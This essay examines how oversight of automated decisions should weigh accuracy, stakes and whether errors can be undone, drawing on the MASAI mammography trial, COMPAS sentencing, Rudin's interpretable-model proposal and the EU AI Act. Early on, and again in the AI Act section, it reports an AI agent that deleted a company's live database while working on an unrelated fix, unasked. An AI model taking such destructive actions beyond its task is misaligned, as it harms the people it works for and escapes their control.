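# How oversight of AI decisions should depend on whether they can be undone

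## What it takes to oversee, contest and undo an automated decision

Automated decision-making means using software to make decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a loan or which patient needs another test. Human oversight means people checking those decisions and correcting the wrong ones. A decision's oversight regime covers who reviews it, when, with what information and with what power to change it. Lawmakers and companies usually choose the regime based on how accurate the system is or how much harm a mistake could do, and less often on whether anyone could undo the mistake.

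*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read each high-risk scan, and one read each low-risk scan. If the system rates a scan as low-risk and the one radiologist also misses the tumour, the woman is wrongly reassured.

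In a second decision, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing among other reasons a high score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts how likely a defendant is to offend again. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had produced the score, because its maker treats the method as a trade secret (Chesterman, 2020, *Through A Glass, Darkly*).

The third involves an AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database while trying to fix something unrelated. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from Railway, which hosted the data.

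### Accuracy, stakes, reversibility and remediability

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right across many cases. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of the women without cancer got a clear result. A health service can learn a lot from those figures, but a particular woman can't tell from them whether she is one of the roughly 15 in every 1,000 healthy women whom the screening flags by mistake.

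The stakes of a decision are the harm it does if it is wrong and nobody corrects it. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) approaches this through severity, which covers a harm's scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and its "irremediable character" (any limits on restoring the earlier situation). The guidance gives software that helps set prison sentences as one example of large scale. The EU's AI Act, as cited in the OECD's glossary, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The OECD guidance treats irreversibility as another word for irremediability. The two often go together, but they are different, and neither is the same as the size of the harm.

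Reversibility describes whether people can undo a decision and its effects, how fast, and at what cost. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict test for the actions of AI agents. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state. Whoever wants to restore that state must already have the power to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An ordinary event log might meet only the first of these conditions.

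A decision can have high stakes and still be easy to reverse. If a payment system sends two million euros to the wrong supplier, but the bank holds large transfers overnight, a phone call the next morning gets the money back. But if an office assistant program emails one patient's test result to a neighbour, nobody can make the neighbour forget it, even though the error concerns only one person. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a backup doesn't help against a disclosure, because the sender still has the original and has lost only its secrecy.

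In the bank example, the payment can be undone only because the bank holds it overnight. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for coordinating several AI agents, lists payments and email to outsiders among the operations that cannot be reversed at all. The database deletion had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used the company's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since given both routes the 48 hours. Whether an act can be undone therefore depends partly on the arrangements around it, which people can build in or leave out.

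Remediability is whether anyone can make a harmed person whole, either by restoring what they lost or by compensating them for it. If a warehouse robot smashes a mass-produced lamp, the damage is irreversible, but the price of a new lamp fully remedies the harm. Imprisonment is much harder to remedy. A court can cancel the rest of a sentence as soon as it finds a mistake, but it cannot give back the months already served, and money only partly makes up for them. Most effects of this reversible decision are irreversible, which is easy to miss if one looks only at whether an appeal exists.

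### The steps of undoing a mistake

Undoing a wrong decision takes four steps. Someone has to notice the error, someone with a recognised right to complain has to contest it, someone with authority has to overturn it, and someone has to restore what the affected person lost or compensate them. Cases drop out at each step, and these losses compound. If people notice half of all wrong decisions, contest half of those and win half of the contests, seven in eight wrong decisions still stand.

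It can be hard to notice that an automated decision has been made, or that it was wrong. People do not always know that software has made a decision about them, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor. A company that loses its live database finds out quickly, but other errors show no sign at first. An interval cancer, for example, is one found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of these on the earlier scan. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a year or more, and interval cancers are often more advanced and harder to treat when they are found.

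Appeal courts look for errors in the reasons a lower court gave, Chesterman notes, and a person who cannot learn the reasons for a decision has little basis for contesting it. Loomis knew his COMPAS score but could not question how the software had reached it. He had standing, and his case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which ruled 7–0 that a court may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing if it observes certain "limitations and cautions", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

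That court could have overturned the sentence and chose not to, but some reviewers have no power to change a decision. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS observes that the external advisory group Ofqual had set up had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

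Restoration usually depends on what someone did beforehand. A deleted database can't be rebuilt from the command that deleted it, so *CoAgent* requires every tool to save whatever a reversal would need before it acts. Railway keeps off-site copies of its customers' data in case of disaster, and it did recover the database that an AI agent had deleted, although its first messages to the customer had suggested that the data was gone (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Restoring even a perfect copy can do damage, because going back to yesterday's version of a shared file erases whatever a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem in controlled tests.

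Where nobody can restore the earlier situation, the OECD lists other remedies: financial compensation, medical or psychological care, and apologies or other acknowledgement. It also lists guarantees that the harm will not happen again, which mostly protect others from future harm.

### Opacity, and two ways of knowing about a system

A decision is opaque to the degree that the people it affects, or those overseeing it, cannot tell why the system made it. Opacity comes mainly from secrecy and complexity. Secrecy is a choice, since the maker of COMPAS, for example, could publish its method, and a court could order it to.

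Complexity is harder to overcome than secrecy. An expert with enough time can work out what some complex systems do, but others are opaque even to the people who built them. This is a particular problem with deep learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of internal settings by training on examples, so no programmer writes the rules it ends up following. Chesterman treats this "natural" opacity as a separate category and gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain. Ending the secrecy around such a system would do little for the people it affects. The OECD similarly says that source code in general may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

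An overseer might also want either an explanation of one decision or a validation of the system's whole record. In the OECD's account, an explanation might give the main factors in the decision or show why a case that looks similar came out differently. Its purpose is to let the affected person challenge the result. Validation means comparing the system's outputs with the truth over many cases and counting the errors.

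A system can pass validation even if nobody can explain any of its decisions. Regulators have similarly long approved drugs on the strength of clinical trials when it was unclear how the drugs worked. But a system that gives a clear reason for every decision may still often be wrong. The OECD warns that requiring explanations can make a system less accurate if its designers have to limit the variables to the number a person can follow.

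The kind of knowledge that matters depends on who is asking. A hospital deciding whether to use a screening system needs validation. Loomis needed an explanation, because he could not have used an error rate over thousands of other defendants to check whether the software had his own history right.

### When a person can check

Prior approval is a check that a decision must pass before it takes effect, as when an agent has to ask before it deletes a file. Live monitoring means watching a system while it acts, with the power to stop it, as a driver does in a car that steers itself. Later review comes after the decision has taken effect and includes appeals by individuals and audits of many cases at once.

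The EDPS categorises oversight a little differently. Its "real-time" oversight covers any check on a system in use before the output takes effect, including prior approval as well as monitoring. It regards this stage as the most consequential because the operator can still prevent the harm. It adds the demanding condition that the operator must have enough time to react and a display that helps them do so.

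Oversight depends on how much the person contributes to the decision, as well as on timing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a route planner as an example. One version offers the driver a single route to accept or refuse, and another offers several to choose from. In the most involved version, the driver and the software work out the journey together, starting with where and when to travel. A person who can only accept or refuse still has a real safety role, but the software has made the whole decision. Chiodo and colleagues think people in this position may be especially prone to fatigue, a lack of courage and automation bias.

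Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because an automated system produced it. A person with this bias may approve a mistake they would have caught working alone.

The effect shows up among specialists. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Deferring to the system can also have legal consequences. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, discusses a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. Bank employees formally made each lending decision but never contested the score. The court concluded that their involvement was not meaningful and that the scoring was in effect a fully automated decision.

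People can also trust algorithms too little. In forecasting experiments that Barot reviews, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human advice, even when the human forecasters were wrong up to twice as often as the algorithm. So knowing that a decision has a reviewer is of fairly little help in predicting how many mistakes the review will catch.

Most institutions would not pay to explain every automated decision in full and also check it before, during and after it takes effect. They therefore need a criterion for deciding how much opacity is acceptable and which checks apply.

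People disagree about what should determine how much explanation and human control an automated decision needs. Some would accept not knowing how a system works if it has a proven record of good outcomes. Many regulators ask for more explanation and more human control as the possible harm grows. Others hold that institutions owe people reasons for certain decisions, however good the system's record is and however easily someone could reverse the result. Still others would allow systems to be more opaque and autonomous where people can find a mistake, reverse it and remedy the harm.

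## The view that proven accuracy makes opacity acceptable

People who would accept an opaque system with a proven record mostly take their examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used cases like these to defend opaque medical AI.

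### Tested results and untested theories

London concludes that in medicine, a careful test of whether something works is often more reliable than the theory that is supposed to explain it. People commonly believe that a trustworthy expert can justify a recommendation by explaining the causes at work. This is reasonable to expect of a structural engineer, who knows most of what determines whether a bridge will stand, but doctors know far less about the body. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. Acting on convincing theories has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong.

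If that is right, insisting on AI that people can follow means that some patients go undiagnosed or have needless tests whenever the simpler system is less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, quote London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models, with no assurance of offsetting benefit, is "simply a lethal prejudice". They reject London's conclusion, for reasons given below.

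Critics of opaque systems often cite a study in which a neural network learned to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate down. Using these ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered those patients, so the researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the network was right about who would die given the usual treatment, which was the question its data could settle, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. This still leaves open how a hospital would notice that mistake.

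London's safeguard is a strict standard of proof. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on. A high score on old scans would not be enough, so before doctors rely on a system, researchers should compare it with existing care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Audits should continue once it is in use.

### Reliability, and the charge of a double standard

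Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn a similar idea into a theory of when doctors may believe an opaque system, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. In their example, staff using a system that calculates chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting today's dose if the system gets doses right most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

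Developers can test a system's reliability by comparing its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking whether a result is only an artefact of how they built the model. Doctors can judge it by how earlier uses turned out and by what experts in the field think of the results. Durán and Jongsma give less weight to programs meant to show how an opaque system reached its answer, though they would still count them as further evidence. Such a program is itself hard to inspect, so a doctor who relies on it needs some reason to think its explanation is accurate.

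They also concede that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but they can't determine which course is better from the system's record of accuracy.

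Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) offer another defence of opacity in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, arguing that critics hold machines to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer may dislike a scruffy applicant within seconds and later sincerely cite the applicant's finances as the reason for a refusal. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, such as which factor weighed most and why it mattered. In their view, it should not have to describe the system's inner workings.

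Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument into two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks weak even if the first is true, since equal opacity could be a reason to demand more transparency from both. Human decision-makers also differ from AI in other ways. People can hold a loan officer to a stated reason and complain when the next applicant is treated differently. And one officer's prejudice affects that officer's customers, while a hidden flaw in widely sold software recurs wherever the software runs. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

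### The MASAI trial

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI comes close to the kind of proof London asks for. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the scan themselves.

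Gommers and colleagues report the final results, which add the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of women affected.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
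| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

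The university announced 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. So the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, but screening found 76 more in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Finding a slow-growing tumour early can spare a woman harsher treatment later, but some tumours never cause trouble, and treating those is a harm known as overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts,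 which is reassuring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

Results from ordinary screening programmes are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 with AI, and a Danish programme in which it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 while false alarms fell. Neither assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

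MASAI is strong evidence that a health service can benefit from software it cannot inspect. Transpara's maker does not share the code, and the software's scores and marks show radiologists where to look without giving a medical reason. But a radiologist made every final decision. The software flagged about 1% of scans as extremely high-risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists' filtering helped keep false alarms down. The trial cannot show what would happen if the software decided alone.

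Some systems do work without human review. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software diagnosed eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease.

### Whether clinicians use an accurate system well

Hatherley and colleagues argue that London is too quick to assume that an accurate system will make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it sensibly. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, and experts and people who regard an algorithm as opaque are the most likely to reject its advice. A somewhat less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they do not use. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, and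 one said it did not have to be very accurate for that.

In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it got almost no benefit from its greater accuracy. Nobody measured why, so the trial does not show that a more interpretable model would have helped them more.

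Hatherley and colleagues argue from research on how people respond to algorithms, and report no trial in which a less accurate, interpretable system beat an opaque one. They wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI benefited patients. MASAI has weakened that point, since it tested radiologists and software together. It also suggests that the two sides are closer than they look, because London asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes, which would pick up the human problems that worry Hatherley and colleagues. If an interpretable system did better in such a trial, it would be the better choice by London's own standard. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, so that choosing them would mean giving up little accuracy.

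Sánchez finds that keeping an accurate but opaque system and attaching an explanation to each output often disappoints. Explanations produced after the fact only approximate what the system did, different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a persuasive explanation may raise a doctor's trust without making it easier to spot a wrong answer. Sánchez rates the evidence for this last effect as weak, and the review is limited because one person chose the studies and did not aim to be exhaustive. Hatherley and colleagues also doubt the value of such explanations, pointing out that if a doctor disagrees with a system's reading of a scan, highlighting the area that influenced it gives the doctor little reason to change their mind. They base their case on systems that people can understand from the start.

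### What an average can hide

A system can do well on average but badly for some people. MASAI contains hints of this. AI-supported screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, although the difference may be due to chance. False alarms were more common with AI among women aged 60 and over. The trial did not record ethnicity, even though up to 35% of the women eligible for screening in the region have an immigrant background, so nobody can use it to check whether the software works equally well across ethnic groups.

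Sánchez recounts a case in which the unequal treatment was large. A commercial program in the United States chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though it predicted costs accurately. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

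Defenders of opacity can answer that researchers found this bias by checking outputs, without needing an explainable system. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* makes this point in defending the use of rigorously tested opaque tools, at least when they are lower-risk. This answer is good for groups that someone thinks to check and has data on, but weaker for groups that nobody recorded.

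Accuracy can also change when a hospital buys new scanners, treats different patients or updates the software. MASAI tested one version of one product on one maker's machines. Even under those conditions, performance may have changed. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial, perhaps because the radiologists got used to the software.

A decline in accuracy could go unnoticed for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a system's overall record. London's rules would have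 kept this program out of use until someone had tested it, so the case counts against careless adoption more than against opacity. It also means that a system's record can justify trust only if it is kept up to date.

### What happens to a person after an error

Even a current and complete accuracy record does not show how soon anyone finds a mistake or what can still be done about it. Further tests usually settle a false alarm, but a missed tumour may keep growing. Two clinics could use the same software and miss the same tumours on the same scans, but one might invite women back after a year and the other after two. The software would be equally accurate at both, yet a woman with a missed tumour would have a better chance of early treatment at the first.

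## The view that oversight should follow the stakes

An accuracy rate counts all mistakes equally. But a bad film recommendation wastes an evening, while wrongly judging a defendant dangerous may lead to years in custody. Most current regulation therefore starts from the harm a decision could do. When the possible harm is greater, regulators accept less opacity and want people to have more control.

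*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Cynthia Rudin co-wrote, connects this to the history of machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past data. The technology developed through work on tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online adverts. An advertiser can ignore a bad guess, but in a high-stakes decision even one false alarm or missed case may be too many.

### Rudin's rule

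Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin calls a model a black box if complexity or secrecy makes it opaque. People can follow the calculations of an interpretable model, which might be a short list of rules or a points system. A weaker version of the proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Buyers could then see what they gain by accepting a black box, and developers would have to at least try an interpretable model.

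The rule allows a black box when it is more accurate than any interpretable model. A hospital could use one, for example, if the best interpretable model missed more tumours. Rudin expects this to be rare, having worked on many high-stakes tasks in healthcare, criminal justice and energy without finding one that needed a complete black box. The rule covers only high-stakes decisions partly because interpretable models take more expert time and computing power to build. Rudin considers that a small burden compared with the harm from a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom.

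The main example is COMPAS, the software that scored Eric Loomis. A program that searches data for simple rules produced a model that fits in a sentence. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone with more than three past offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

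Those extra inputs create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, and the mistakes are independent, nearly three-quarters of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see it at once in a published model. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could follow its calculations if the company disclosed them.

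### The evidence on accuracy

American judges have often let prosecutors use secret software on the assumption that it works better. One Pennsylvania court refused to let independent scientists review a DNA program, reasoning that its maker could not sell it if it were available for free. Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* that secret software does not work better, at least for the kind of data courts mostly use to predict reoffending.

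Neural networks, the layered models used in deep learning, work best on raw data such as images, sound and long texts. On tables of facts, such as a person's age and number of arrests, most modern methods are about equally accurate, including some that produce very simple models. One proposed explanation is that chance has a large effect on whether someone is arrested again, so many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

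This is good evidence against buying a secret tool to predict reoffending, although several of the studies behind it are Rudin's own. It is not evidence that the simple tools are good enough to use in sentencing. If chance matters that much, an interpretable model can match COMPAS and still be poor at predicting whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

Garrett and Rudin also think black boxes do worse in practice because they hide errors. Court data has plenty of errors and gaps. Virginia's sentencing commission found that the type of drug was missing from 49% of the drug cases it examined, and the value of the stolen goods was missing from 68% of larceny cases. In New York City, after a judge ordered the medical examiner to disclose the code of its DNA software, concerns about the software's accuracy came to light, and the office later stopped using it. Such cases show that secrecy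 can protect a bad tool, but they don't show how often lawyers and judges would catch errors in a model they could read. Garrett and Rudin conclude that the government should have to justify any black box it uses in a criminal case.

There is less evidence for images. Garrett and Rudin cite a 2019 study in which an interpretable system classified objects as accurately as black boxes did. It could show, for example, that it had identified a woodpecker by its bright red cap. But the study does not establish that a similar system could match the best software at finding tumours, and nobody has built an interpretable equivalent of the large language models that run most AI agents. Rudin's rule would therefore keep COMPAS out of court but would have little effect on agents for now. For such systems, regulators who want oversight to follow the stakes have relied more on human control.

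### The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU published in 2024, is the most developed law of this kind. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives opacity as one reason for the law, because opaque systems can hide unfair treatment. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Most other systems face light duties or none.

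Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as certain medical devices, that already needs an outside safety check. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in eight areas, from border control to education. They include scoring a person's creditworthiness, marking students' work, predicting whether someone will reoffend, helping officials examine asylum and visa applications, and helping judges apply the law.

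Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which the developer must assess before selling the system or putting it into service. Adding a human reviewer does not make a listed use less high-risk. A developer can claim an exemption if the system only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

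Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

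This is a duty to make control possible. It differs from Rudin's rule because a developer can meet it with a black box if the overseers have adequate tools for interpreting the output. The power to "reverse the output" is also limited. An official can overrule a recommendation to reject an asylum claim, but that does not bring back someone the country has already deported.

None of this binds anyone yet. Article 14 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which would give developers an agreed way to show that they comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines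 in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the EU for delaying the demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive, without reducing them. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure how many wrong decisions they prevent.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and takes a simpler approach. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated film recommendation is not significant enough to be covered, and a loan refusal is not covered if a bank employee really makes the decision. One exception is for people who give explicit consent, but the company must still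 let them contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

The outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on whether the credit agency or the lender that used its score had made the decision. The lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

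The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. If producing the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22 even though it could explain the score, and the lender could not explain it.

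The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by placing a passive employee at the end of an automated process. The AI Act goes further, since a listed use stays high-risk even with a fully engaged reviewer. But Article 22 covers some systems that the Act regulates lightly, because its scope depends on the effect on the person, not on a fixed list of uses.

### Loans and deportations

A major advantage of judging by stakes is that a regulator can do it before a system has made any decisions. A record like the one from the MASAI trial takes years to build, but anyone can see in advance that software for assessing asylum claims could do great harm, and that judgement still holds after the software is updated.

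A list of uses can still miss harmful actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the laws that apply to them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. A coding agent that can change a company's cloud systems generally faces only transparency duties under the AI Act, plus cybersecurity law if its code goes into certain products. The agent that deleted a live database on Railway would probably count as a coding agent, even though deleting data without a backup is very hard to undo.

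The high-risk class also groups together decisions that differ greatly in how far they can be undone. If a bank's software wrongly rejects a borrower and someone spots the mistake, the bank can still grant the loan. The borrower may have lost a particular flat, but can usually look for another. But suppose software wrongly casts doubt on an asylum seeker's evidence, officials reject the claim, and the country deports the applicant. A court may later overturn the rejection, but it cannot undo what happened to the person after deportation. Annex III covers both kinds of software. It even puts asylum claims and visa applications in the same entry, though a tourist who is wrongly refused a visa can often apply again.

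Article 14 leaves some room to treat these cases differently because it requires oversight to fit the risks and the context. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this flexibility to a 2020 Commission policy paper. The policy paper's options included human approval before a decision takes effect and human review afterwards, depending on the system's use and its effects on people. But Griesel and Matschak think the flexibility is limited because the duty covers only high-risk systems.

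The Act's most specific extra safeguard does not depend on how easily a mistake can be corrected either. Two qualified people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and mistakes in those fields can be very hard to correct.

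Defenders of the view can reply that this objection applies only to a crude list. Permanent harm is worse than temporary harm, so a sound measure of stakes already includes permanence, as the OECD's account of severity does. By that measure, a wrongful deportation has higher stakes than a refused loan and gets stricter oversight without another criterion.

The reply is convincing when the harm itself is permanent, as with a death, but weaker when repair depends on local arrangements. Two countries could use the same software for the same purpose, assessing asylum claims. A mistake would be far easier to repair if the country let applicants stay until their appeals were over than if it deported them at once. To include that difference in the stakes, a regulator would have to examine each country's procedures, which a developer selling across Europe may not know. The view would then lose some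 of its advantage of settling the matter in advance. The reply can be tested against the written rules, because Article 7 of the AI Act includes reversibility among the factors for adding uses to the high-risk list, and one can check whether it changes the oversight that a system gets.

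## The view that people are owed reasons whatever can be undone

Regulators who judge a system by its accuracy or its stakes want explanations mainly to help prevent harm. Some philosophers and legal scholars think institutions owe people reasons for important decisions even when giving them would not prevent harm. In their view, an institution cannot justify leaving a decision unexplained by showing that its system is usually right, or by promising to reverse any mistake.

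In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its maker kept it secret, so the fired teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had lost colleagues, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) works out what the city owed the fired teachers.

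### Knowing the rules

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without being too burdensome.

The interest here is in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to plan around the rules of the institutions they live under, have some say in those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most when they cannot avoid an institution and have little power within it, as with a court or a welfare office.

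An explanation that serves this interest does not have to trace every step of the software's calculation. To plan, people need to know the rule and what generally helps someone satisfy it. To object to a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for the decision. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly flagged many seasonal workers as having earned too much in the months when they claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning more about how the software had handled their files.

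One objection is that people need only evidence of a mistake, which is easier to provide than reasons. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. Nobody explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and would not know what a red score was supposed to measure or whether it was a fair reason to reject them.

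The answer is convincing, but it suggests many people would also need help to use an explanation. Vredenburgh accepts this and wants institutions to provide free experts. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, it sent people notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

Vredenburgh's right does not apply to low-stakes decisions, and an institution may use a complex system if it can describe the rules in simpler terms. But when a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right rules out any procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply. This test does not depend on how easily someone could reverse the decision.

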